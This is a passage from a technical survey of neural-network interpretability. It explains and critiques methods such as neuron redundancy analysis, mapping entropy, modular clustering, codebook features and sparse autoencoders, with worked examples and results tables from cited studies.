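| 0.1 | 659 | 95.6% | 56.5% | 32.5% |

If only highly correlated units count as redundant, the figure is about 19%, not 85%. Most of the other units that Dalvi and colleagues removed were not near-copies of any unit. Either the tasks didn't need them, or the new classifiers found the same information elsewhere. Whether a unit is redundant therefore depends on the task. In the last row, the classifier can still identify parts of speech but does little better than chance at telling whether a sentence is positive or negative.

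The 92% for XLNet is also too high as an overall figure, because it covers only the four word-labelling tasks. The paper's detailed results average about 85% across all eleven tasks, the same as for BERT.

In these experiments the language model always ran in full, and only the classifiers reading its activations received fewer units. The results therefore don't show that BERT would still work with 85% of its units removed.

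Even a very high correlation doesn't make a unit redundant. Suppose one unit's activation is the brightness of a photo, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. A second unit's activation is also the brightness, but with 0.1 added if the photo contains a dog. If half the photos at every brightness contain dogs, the correlation between the units is about 0.98. Yet a later unit can detect dogs perfectly by subtracting the first activation from the second. After the two units are merged, a photo of a dog is indistinguishable from a slightly brighter photo without one.

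Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, make the same point with two measurements that each separate two classes poorly. Within each class, one measurement tends to be high when the other is low. Adding the two cancels this variation, so the sum separates the classes well. They conclude that only perfectly correlated variables are truly redundant.

Perfect correlation still allows one unit to be a scaled or shifted copy of the other, which a simple average handles badly. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives a better way to merge such units, writing one activation as a multiple of the other plus a constant:

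h₂ ≈ αh₁ + β

The remaining unit can then take over both contributions if its outgoing weight becomes c₁ + αc₂ and the next layer's bias increases by βc₂. If h₂ is always exactly 0.2 less than h₁, this correction fixes the example with weights of 1 and −1, because the pair contributes a constant 0.2 that the bias can supply.

The part of h₂ that this formula can't reproduce has a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of h₂, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.98, this factor is about 20%, and in the brightness example the leftover part contains the information about dogs. At 0.3, it is 95%. Correlation therefore gives a rough idea of how much detail a merger discards, but even a small leftover can contain what a person or a later unit needs.

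### Mapping entropy

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, look for the subset of units that best preserves the statistics of the whole layer, rather than comparing units in pairs. They use mapping entropy, a measure from physics, to choose which units to keep, and drop the rest without merging any.

They first reduce each activation to its sign, so each input gives the layer a pattern of pluses and minuses, and count how often each pattern φ occurs. Dropping units makes some patterns look identical. The method adds up the frequencies of those patterns and divides the total equally among them, as someone would have to do who saw only the remaining units. Mapping entropy measures how far this reconstruction is from the true frequencies:

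S = Σ p(φ) log [p(φ) / p̄(φ)]

where p is the true frequency and p̄ the reconstructed one. A lower value means a better reconstruction. Here is an example with two units, A and B.

| Signs of A and B | True frequency | Reconstructed from A | Reconstructed from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| + − | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| − + | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| − − | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Keeping A gives a mapping entropy of zero, while keeping B gives 0.28 bits, so the method keeps A.

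Mapping entropy can be zero even when the remaining units don't preserve every distinction in the full layer, although Mele and colleagues describe it as a loss of distinguishability. In the example, A has the same value for "+ +" and "+ −". The reconstruction is perfect only because B is positive exactly half the time, whatever A's value. If B were positive for cats and negative for dogs, dropping it would lose that distinction completely, and the mapping entropy would still be zero.

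The researchers acknowledge that using only signs also discards the size of every activation. Activations of 0.9 and 0.7 both become a plus, so the method can't distinguish them even when the next layer depends on the difference.

They tested the method on "student" networks that imitate a smaller "teacher" network. When a ten-unit student consisted of exact copies of a teacher's two units, the best pair contained one copy of each. A trained student's units were only near-copies, and the method had to keep four of them before it represented both teacher units equally. With a five-unit teacher and a 25-unit student, it had to keep 15. The method has no access to the output, so it treats small differences between near-copies as worth preserving even if they don't affect what the network does.

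In two classification tasks with 30 hidden units, the chosen subsets usually preserved behaviour better than random subsets of the same size, especially when fewer than half the units remained. One task was telling handwritten 1s from 7s. In the other, the researchers first had to readjust the output bias, because otherwise accuracy fell to about 50%. They didn't compare the method with any that use weights or labels.

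That other task was to tell smooth signals from rough ones. Training produced 15 units that each responded to a small part of the signal and 15 that responded to an alternating pattern across all of it. Either group could do the task without the other. Late in training, when the method kept ten or more units, it took nearly all of them from the alternating group. Someone who studied only those units could correctly explain one way the network can tell the signals apart, but would have no reason to suspect that it also had a different way.

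## Explaining neurons in groups instead of one by one

Researchers can sort a network's units into groups, often called modules, and give each group one label. Unlike merging units, which shrinks the network, this shortens only the description and leaves every unit and weight in place. The network's behaviour can't change, so only the explanation can lose information. Labelling groups is appealing for a model like Llama 3.1 8B, because nobody could read a description of every unit but somebody might read a few hundred group labels.

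Another reason for using groups, given in *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), is that a single unit may be poor evidence that a feature is present, since units often have several meanings and overlap with one another. Their method finds the image patches that activate each unit most strongly, sorts those patches into sets that produce similar activations, and groups units whose sets match.

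### Cutting a network into groups

Groups can also come from the weights alone. Treat each unit as a point, and join two units whenever a weight connects them, using the weight's size as the strength of the connection and ignoring its sign. A good group has strong connections inside it and weak ones to everything else. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, score a set of groups with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

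n-cut = Σ W(group, rest) / vol(group)

Here W is the total strength of the connections leaving a group, and vol is the group's volume, the sum of its units' connection strengths, so a connection between two members counts twice. A lower n-cut means the groups are more cleanly separated.

Suppose units A and B feed units C and D. The weights from A to C and from B to D are 0.9, and the other two are 0.1. Grouping A with C and B with D gives each group a volume of 2, with connections totalling 0.2 leaving it, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. Grouping A with D and B with C gives 1.8. Dividing by volume discourages splitting off one weakly connected unit, because all of a lone unit's connections leave its group, which adds the maximum of 1 to the score.

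If we pick a group at random and follow one of its connections, chosen with probability proportional to its strength, the chance of ending up in a different group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups. In the example, that is 0.2/2, or 10%.

A large network has far too many possible groupings to check, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where A lists the connection strengths between units and D lists each unit's total connection strength. Each eigenvector of this matrix gives every unit a number, and the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give similar numbers to strongly connected units. In the example, the first eigenvector gives all four units the same number, and the next gives 1 to units A and C and −1 to units B and D. K-means then groups the units by these numbers.

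### Trained networks are slightly clusterable

Filan and colleagues split the neurons in each image classifier into 12 groups and compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps the weights' values but destroys their arrangement. Some networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, and some had 90% of their weights pruned.

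| Network and data | Training | N-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
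| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles, sometimes by a small margin. ResNet-50, for example, scored 4.13, against 4.19 for its shuffles. The result also depends on the number of groups. When the researchers split each of 40 pruned fully connected networks into two groups of neurons instead of 12, none beat its shuffles.

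A network can be more modular than a shuffled version of itself without being very modular. An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 groups means that about 70% of the connection strength in a typical group goes to neurons in other groups. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, an earlier version of the study, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

A clean cut between groups of neurons also doesn't show that the groups mean anything. Filan and colleagues trained networks to memorise 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, and these networks became about as clusterable as those trained to recognise digits. Networks given too many random images to memorise did not, so clusterability seems to come from learning. But random pixels contain no loops or strokes, so a person would struggle to say what any group in the networks that memorised them was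 for.

Some results connect clusterability to the structure of a task. When pruned networks were trained to add two different digits shown side by side, their average n-cut was 8.46, against 9.18 after shuffling. When the two digits were always the same, so that identifying one was enough, the gap was much smaller (8.92 against 9.04).

### Testing whether the groups have distinct jobs

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues looked for evidence that such groups perform distinct sub-tasks. They split each network into 16 groups, or 32 for ImageNet classifiers, then divided each group by layer. They compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), presents the same study with extra checks.

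They considered a group important if silencing it lowered accuracy a lot, and coherent if its members responded to related things. To measure coherence, they generated an image to excite the whole group as much as possible and recorded how strongly the group responded. They also tried measuring coherence by class, checking whether silencing a group lowered accuracy much more on some classes than on others.

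To combine the results, they converted each group's rank among its controls to a number p, from 0.025 for the best to 0.975 for the worst, and averaged −ln p. They call this average the Fisher statistic, and it would be about 0.98 for random groups. An excellent group raises it much more than a bad group lowers it. If half the groups beat all their controls and the other half lost to all of theirs, the statistic would be 1.86.

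A separate effect measure describes the typical group. It averages 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from silencing a group and μ is the average damage from silencing its controls, so 1 means no difference. These are the importance results for groups based on weights across the whole network:

| Network | Fisher statistic (chance is 0.98) | Effect measure (no difference is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 |
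| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

Every network had more highly important groups than chance would produce, but in three of the five, the typical group mattered less than a random one. The 0.68 for VGG on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about half as much damage as a random group. So clustering can find groups worth studying, but labelling all of them would mean labelling many that do nothing special.

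The groups did better on coherence. The strongest result came from grouping VGG's units by how closely their activations correlate. The generated images excited these groups roughly twice as much as they excited random groups. This isn't very surprising, since an image that excites one of several correlated units will tend to excite the others. Groups based on weights in VGG-16 also beat their controls, but by only about 10 to 15%.

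The class tests mostly failed, and silencing a group often affected the classes more evenly than silencing random units did. Labels like "the dog group" would therefore usually be wrong for these networks. Labels for textures or shapes might be right, but the tests can't provide them because they don't identify what a group does.

Groups could also pass both tests just by containing several copies of the same unit. Filan argues against this partly by retraining VGG without dropout or a penalty on large weights, which should leave fewer copies. Filan reports that many groups still passed. However, the thesis gives the same figures for importance as for coherence in these networks, so at least one set is presumably a copying error.

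### Similar inputs, different effects

The cat and dog units from the earlier example respond to different photos but have the same effect on the "animal" score, so they belong together only if we group units by their effect rather than by what they detect. Units can also respond to the same feature but have different effects. Two units might both respond to a closed loop in a handwritten digit, with one raising the score for 6 and the other raising the score for 9.

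Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how often such disagreements arise. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. They then compared every pair of units within a layer using eight measures of similarity. Four were "upstream", based on whether two units' activations vary together or react to the same pixels. The other four were "downstream", based on how changing the units affects the network's outputs or error.

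For each measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score:

Q = Σ (e − a²)

The sum is over all groups. For each group, e is the share of the layer's total similarity that lies between its members, and a is the share assigned to its members when each pair's similarity is split equally between its two units. Two equal groups with no similarity between them score 0.5. If similarity is spread evenly, the score is about zero.

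Upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings of units, and so did downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. The same gap appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly. Which units form a module in these networks therefore depends on the kind of measure used, and a label based on what a group responds to may be a poor guide to the effect of switching that group off.

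Dropout raised modularity more than anything else Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each job over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within each group became near-copies of one another, probably because a copy could replace a unit that training had switched off. This may also explain why dropout made Filan's networks more clusterable. A group of copies is easy to label, but it isn't a module in the ordinary sense of a part with its own sub-task.

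*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that when a problem is modular, training with noise that grows with a unit's activation drives networks towards solutions that match the problem's structure. Digit recognition may not have a modular structure.

### Training networks to separate

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, use a simpler measure of clusterability, the share of a layer's squared weights that connect units in the same group:

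C = Σ(same group) Wᵢⱼ² / Σ(all) Wᵢⱼ²

The four-unit example scores 0.99. A layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, split into two groups, scores only 0.6, where random groups would score 0.5. The paper calls such groups enmeshed, and reports much the same result for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

Grouping units can miss modules that a network does have. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and looked for one part needed for only one task and another part needed for only a second task. In networks with tanh units, no grouping based on each unit's preferred task worked, and the separation score was 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 after a rotation that mixed the units, and to 0.47 with a more flexible mixture. The modules in these networks lay along directions that combine units rather than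 in sets of units.

Large language models may also divide their units by subject, even if the weights between groups are dense. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 tasks and found that they relied on overlapping units when they came from the same domain, such as social reasoning, and on distinct units otherwise.

Golechha and colleagues wanted groups that people could study separately, so they trained networks to have them. They assigned units to groups arbitrarily, usually before training began, and minimised

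ordinary loss − λC

where λ sets how much separation counts. The arbitrary assignment does no harm, because the units in an untrained layer are interchangeable. Unlike training for sparse weights, this leaves the connections inside each group as dense as before.

They then pruned each CIFAR-10 network down to the connections needed for one class at a time. The resulting circuits had 61.25% more weights on average in the ordinary network than in the separated one. They tested whether each of four groups was sufficient for a class by running the network with only that group switched on, and whether it was necessary by switching only that group off. One group was both sufficient and necessary for trucks.

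Golechha and colleagues report no loss of performance on the models and tasks they tried. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly even when its groups of neurons were completely separate. For individual layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, they recorded the most separation each layer could reach before performance fell, so the absence of loss there is partly true by definition. They leave the full trade-off between separation and performance on harder tasks for future work.

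An earlier method from Filan and colleagues penalises the eigenvalues used in spectral clustering. On shrunken MNIST images, test accuracy without pruning was 95.7% without the penalty and 95.9% with it. With pruning, the penalty reduced the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 but also lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%. A pruned network may have too few weights left to keep its groups separate without losing accuracy.

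Different groups of neurons can do the same job. After Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with four groups, all four failed individually on only about 1% of test examples, compared with 30% for an ordinary version. But on many examples, three of the four groups each gave the right answer alone. This suggests that the groups overlap, or that the rest of the model was mostly responsible for the correct answers. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) addresses this by also training different groups to handle different inputs, and reports groups that specialise in categories such as dogs or vehicles, with close to normal accuracy.

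### What a group label can hide

Suppose nine of the ten units in a group have an activation of 0.9 for dogs and zero for wheels, and the tenth has zero for dogs and 0.9 for wheels. A method that groups units by their effects could easily put them together, for example if they all raise the score for "street scene". The group's average activation is 0.81 for dogs and 0.09 for wheels, so "dogs" looks like the right label.

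Averaging makes a description less sensitive to noise in single units. If each unit has independent noise of the same size, averaging ten of them cuts the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3. But it cuts the signal from the wheel unit by a factor of 10, so that unit becomes harder to notice as the group grows. Generating an image to excite the whole group would have the same weakness, because an image of a dog is the easiest way to excite the group.

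Even a label that covers all the members may be a guess. The group in Golechha's network that was best at recognising ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds, and the researchers suggest that it detects pointed fronts. But ships, aeroplanes and birds also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, so "blue background" would fit equally well as a label.

Checking a group's label requires knowing which units it covers, and some tools don't provide this. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used a tool that returned between 286 and 755 labelled groups of units for each prompt. The tool gave the number of units in each group but didn't list them, so it was impossible to check whether the groups overlapped or whether every unit fitted its label.

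A list of the group's members makes the wheel unit easy to find. After putting the units on a common scale, a researcher can compare each one with the average of the others on a wide range of images, and look at the images where they differ most. For the tenth unit, these would be photos of dogs and photos of wheels, and the wheel photos would reveal a response that the label omits. The researcher can then replace that unit's activation on the wheel photos with the average of the other nine, which is zero, and leave everything else unchanged. If the network's output changes, the label omits something the network uses. If it doesn't, another wheel unit may be compensating, so the researcher should repeat the test, replacing the activations of all the units that respond to wheels at the same time.

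## Replacing activations with codes from a learned codebook

Group labels describe a network without changing it, so any detail they omit can still affect the output. Tamkin and colleagues instead changed the network, replacing each activation vector in its layers with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a fixed list called a codebook. A person can then look up which inputs activate each code rather than interpret thousands of finely graded numbers.

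### From activation vector to codes

The codebook compares the activation vector a with every code cᵢ using cosine similarity:

sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. The k codes most similar to the activation a are active, and their sum replaces a.

Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and the activation vector is (0.9, 0.3). Its cosine similarities to the codes are 0.95, 0.82 and 0.32. With k = 1 the output is (1, 0), and with k = 2 it is (1.6, 0.8). An activation vector of (0.8, 0.3) has the same nearest codes, so later layers receive the same output for both vectors.

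With k = 1, replacing activations with codes amounts to clustering whole activation vectors, as researchers do with k-means to extract finite state machines. Here, however, later layers receive only the cluster's representative, and the network can adapt to it.

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to transformers that had already learned their task. They put them after the MLP blocks, after the attention heads (which bring in information from earlier in the text), or after both. They then trained the whole network further to minimise

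L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(a), a)

where L_LM is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions, C(a) is the codebook's output, MSE is the average squared difference and λ is 1. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. The MSE term keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this term the codes can grow until training becomes unstable. The term adjusts only the codes, because letting it pull on the activations as well damaged the network.

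Training calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the penalty. A tiny change in an activation usually leaves the same codes active, so the calculation gives zero and the earlier layers can't learn from it. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains for autoencoders with codebooks, the network computes its output from the code, but training calculates the adjustments as if the original vector had passed straight through. In Tamkin's networks, training also adjusts the active codes, but not the others.

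The network had to be trained along with the codebooks to perform well. On Wikipedia articles, a model predicted about 46% of tokens correctly when all its weights could change, but only 31% when just the codebooks could. The codes therefore describe a network that has changed to fit them, and may not describe the original.

### How many bits a codebook can carry

The capacity of a codebook is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce. With C codes, of which k are active, that is

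log₂ (C choose k) = log₂ [C! / (k! (C − k)!)]

rounded up to a whole number of bits. For example, picking 8 codes out of 10,000 one at a time gives about 10,000⁸ sequences, or 106.3 bits. The order doesn't affect the sum, so 8! = 40,320 sequences give the same output. This takes off 15.3 bits and leaves 91.

| What the layer passes on | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 activations at 16 bits each | 16,384 |
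| 1,024 activations at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 |
| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 |
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 |

Codebooks on attention heads restrict information less than the table suggests, because each head has its own codebook. Tamkin's largest model has 16 heads per layer, so with 8 codes per head they can together carry 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits, about a third of the 4-bit figure. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLP blocks also still pass on ordinary activations.

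### A task with 100 known states

Tamkin and colleagues invented a task with known features, TokFSM, to check whether codes match real features. It uses a finite state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state leads to ten randomly chosen others with equal probability. The data are random walks through the machine, written as digits, so the states 18, 00 and 39 become 180039. A four-layer transformer predicts the next digit. This is the small transformer whose 128 units per MLP layer showed no consistent pattern.

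Nobody can predict which of ten equally likely states will come next, so even a perfect network often gets the next digit wrong. A better test is how often the network moves to a permitted state when it generates its own sequence.

| Where the codebooks are | Active codes (k) | Codebook size | Next digit correct | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
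| Attention heads and MLPs | 1 | 10,000 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 | 2,000 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 | 20,000 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 | 20,000 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Tamkin and colleagues focused on the network in the third row, where each codebook has only one active code at a time. That makes it the easiest to read, but it is the least accurate. Its next-digit accuracy is only about one percentage point below the original's, yet more than a third of its transitions are invalid.

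In the last three MLP layers, some codes activate on the second digit of a particular state. One code in the third MLP layer, for example, activates on the 0 of 40. Other codes activate on a particular digit after a particular state, such as a 3 after 82. There are 686 such combinations, far more than the 128 units.

They then used the codes to detect states. They compared each code with the unit that best detected the same state, setting the unit's threshold so that it caught the same proportion of true cases as the code. When a code activated, the state was present 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best units.

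Swapping codes showed that the network uses them. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active MLP codes with those for another state and let the network continue. Across 500 random transitions, its predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. The shift was even closer to complete for codes that combine a state with a digit. Changing the codes in only one MLP layer, or only in the attention heads, had much less effect, so the network stores the state across several MLP layers.

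This is strong evidence that the codes have the meanings the researchers gave them, but only in a network that has become much worse at its task. The size of the codebooks doesn't explain the drop in valid transitions, because identifying one of 686 combinations takes only 9.4 bits and each codebook can carry about 13.3. The network may need to pass on more than the current state, or training may not have found good codes. Most codes never activated after training. The four MLP layers used 11, 1,027, 943 and 247 of their 10,000 codes, which limits them to about 3.5, 10.0, 9.9 and 7.9 bits.

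### Which states share a code

In the first MLP layers, nearly every code that represents a state represents only one, but in later layers several states often share a code. Tamkin and colleagues found that the network's next-token predictions were much more alike for states that share a code than for random pairs of states.

Some of these mergers could be harmless. Suppose that after either state 18 or state 52, a 3 can only be the start of 39. Once the network has read the 3, the next digit has to be 9, and the machine is then in state 39. Nothing that follows depends on whether it came from 18 or 52, which is the same condition that makes two histories safe to merge when extracting a finite state machine. But the shared predictions were only similar on average, and merging states with slightly different successors can cause invalid transitions.

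The codebook therefore tends to drop distinctions that barely affect the output, and those may be the ones a person wants. Someone who saw only a shared code in the last layer couldn't tell whether the machine had come from state 18 or state 52, but could look for the answer in an earlier layer.

### The price in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also tried codebooks on a language model with 410 million weights, trained further on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

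| Model | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410 million weights, no codebooks | 50.52% |
| 160 million weights, no codebooks | 46.75% |
| 410 million, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 46.68% |
| 410 million, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 48.44% |
| 410 million, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 42.47% |
| 410 million, MLP activations in 16 parts, k = 64 for each | 48.46% |

With 8 active codes per attention head, the codebook model was about as accurate as an ordinary one less than half its size. Codebooks compress the information that passes between layers, but they add weights to the network, and even with a fast search for the nearest codes, the model generated text at about half its normal speed. Accuracy fell less on simple children's stories, from 59.27% to 57.91% for a one-layer model.

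In return, some codes had clear meanings, such as months of the year or names beginning with B. Activating the codes for a topic also changed what the model wrote about. When every active code in the relevant heads was a football code, 95% of the model's texts mentioned football, up from 7.5%.

Codes detected simple patterns such as dates more precisely than the best units did, by more than 30% on average. But Tamkin and colleagues had chosen codes that already looked meaningful, which they acknowledge could slightly favour the codes. They also report that they could not identify a meaning for many codes in the larger model. Researchers could study the ordinary 160-million-weight model instead, so at this level of accuracy the codebook is worthwhile only if its codes are easier to understand than the smaller model's parts.

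### Losing the strength of an activation

The activation vectors (0.9, 0.3) and (1.8, 0.6) point in the same direction, so they are replaced with the same codes. A code can record that a review is positive but not how positive it is.

Tamkin and colleagues see advantages in codes that are either on or off. When a unit's activation doubles, it isn't clear whether the feature is stronger in the input or the network assigns a higher probability to its presence. One activation can also represent different things at different strengths. For example, three later units could compute x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 from an activation x. The first is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. A code that is either on or off can't do this. To represent degrees, the network can use different codes for different levels, or activate several codes together.

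In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested the effect of discarding only how strongly each feature activates. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and similar networks called transcoders that predict an MLP block's output from its input, but allowed each feature only the values 0 and 1. One ordinary feature shows why they expected this to make features easier to interpret. Its stronger activations were on descriptive text inside Python code, but its weakest were on all sorts of unrelated text.

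A feature's score measured how well a language model could describe the feature from examples and then use the description to pick out new text that activates it. On a model with 135 million weights, on-or-off features scored as well as or better than ordinary ones on average, but they rebuilt the network's activations less accurately. Some on-or-off features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no ordinary feature in the same layer was active on more than 10%. When features that activate more often counted for more, on-or-off features often scored slightly worse.

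Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information previously held in weak activations moved into these constantly active features. They don't recommend the method for most purposes. Their single run on a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was more encouraging. On-or-off features scored better there even when frequent features counted for more (0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests).

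Even a perfect score can be misleading. One on-or-off feature seemed to detect the word "search" and its variants, but several uses of "search" in the examples didn't activate it. The score didn't reflect these misses because the test compared the feature with random text, in which the word seldom appears.

### Codes in a game-playing world model

Some networks already contain a codebook for reasons other than interpretability, so they can test whether codes are readable whenever a network uses them. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) examines one such network, IRIS, an agent that learns a model of its world, in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. IRIS turns each image of the game into a combination of codes from a set of 512 and predicts which codes will come next.

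They recorded 714 games and made a heatmap for each active code using Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a chosen part of a network. They cut out the highlighted regions and passed them to ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on photographs, which turned each region into a vector. They counted a code as consistent if its vectors were close to their average.

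For most codes, the regions were barely more alike than randomly chosen ones. A few codes had a recognisable subject, such as stone, grass, water or the numbers in the player's inventory. Some pairs of codes looked very consistent when they appeared together, but the two most frequent pairs each appeared in only about 0.1% of images, and one of them appeared in only one game.

The method has weaknesses. Eaton and colleagues discarded about 90% of the heatmaps because they were blank, so the results may not represent the other times the codes were active. The layers before the codebook combine information from the whole image, so each code depends on all of it, and a code for "night", for example, might have no particular region to highlight. ResNet-50 learned from photographs and may miss similarities that matter in the game. Rare codes can also score well by chance, because a code with only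 one region matches its own average perfectly.

The researchers reached the same conclusion when they looked at random samples of the regions, so ResNet-50 is unlikely to be the whole problem. But this check relied on the same heatmaps. Swapping codes, as in the finite-state experiment, would have been a better test. If replacing a supposed water code with a grass code turned water into grass in the rebuilt image, the water code would have a clear meaning even if its heatmaps didn't show one.

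The two studies are compatible. In the finite-state network, one code had to replace a block's entire output when one state mattered, so giving each state its own code was a natural solution. In IRIS, the codes only have to rebuild the image in combination, so an object doesn't need its own code. Eaton's results are good evidence that a codebook doesn't guarantee readable codes, but weaker evidence that these codes have no meaning.

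### Codes compared with sparse autoencoders

An SAE leaves the original network unchanged and keeps the strength of each feature. It rewrites an activation vector as

x = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b + e

where dᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ is its strength (usually zero), b is a constant and e is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Recent codebook methods also leave the network alone, but give each token a single code.

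Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, used codes from a learned codebook to predict a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's. They removed the direction of an important word's code from the representation of the whole text, then measured how much worse a separate classifier did. They compared this drop with the drop from removing the ten most active sparse autoencoder directions.

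Removing codes reduced accuracy more than removing the directions of a similar cross-layer SAE in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. For Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, accuracy on film reviews fell by 30% with the code removed and by 0.7% with the SAE directions removed. But for BERT on news articles, accuracy fell by 13% with the code removed and by 55% with the SAE directions removed.

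Garg and colleagues also showed 14 people clouds of words that shared a code, and asked them to guess whether the model had judged a film review positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54%, close to chance, for word clouds from ordinary clustering. The study used only 19 reviews and didn't include SAEs. The method's decoder also receives the original activations alongside the codes, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the codes contain everything the higher layer needs.

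In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), the codes again had larger effects than groups based on an SAE. Removing a code's average direction changed a Qwen model's confidence on film reviews by 0.30, compared with 0.06 for the SAE groups. About 400 codes covered most test examples, while most SAE groups were rarely active. But the SAE groups used only the strongest feature for each token. The comparison therefore tests an SAE as a clustering method rather than as a way to break an activation vector into parts. Yu and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary.

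A single code suits someone who wants one short answer to what a token represents. An SAE works better when several features are present at once, because the codebook would need a separate code for every combination. Twenty features that can each be present or absent have about a million combinations.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

SAEs also discard information, namely the remainder e. The network normally still uses this remainder, but an explanation based on the SAE's features leaves it out. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the remainder in language models from Google and Meta.

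Simple linear formulas applied to the original activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in an SAE's reconstruction error, depending on the SAE, so the error isn't just random noise. They usually predicted the size of the error even better. Larger SAEs had smaller errors, but mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that linear formulas couldn't predict stayed roughly constant in size as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features was fixed.

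Engels and colleagues think the predictable part contains features that larger SAEs would learn, while the rest may be something different. SAEs trained on the rest learned less interpretable features. Leaving out either part made the model's next-token predictions worse, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives one reason why SAEs might always miss some information. If information is spread evenly over many directions but the SAE may use only K of them, then under simplified assumptions the proportion it can recover shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows. SAEs are better at finding features concentrated in one direction than at recording diffuse ones, because a concentrated feature uses few of the K directions. Allowing more active features helps only gradually. In *Representation Alignment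 Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), raising the limit from 32 to 128 for one Google model reduced the reported error by 23%.

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that the features are the right ones. The vector (1.2, 0) can be described exactly as one feature in the direction (1, 0) with a strength of 1.2, or as the sum of two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that for activations along a single line, infinitely many SAEs can have zero error, including pairs of SAEs whose directions are almost entirely unrelated.

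### Sentences as codes

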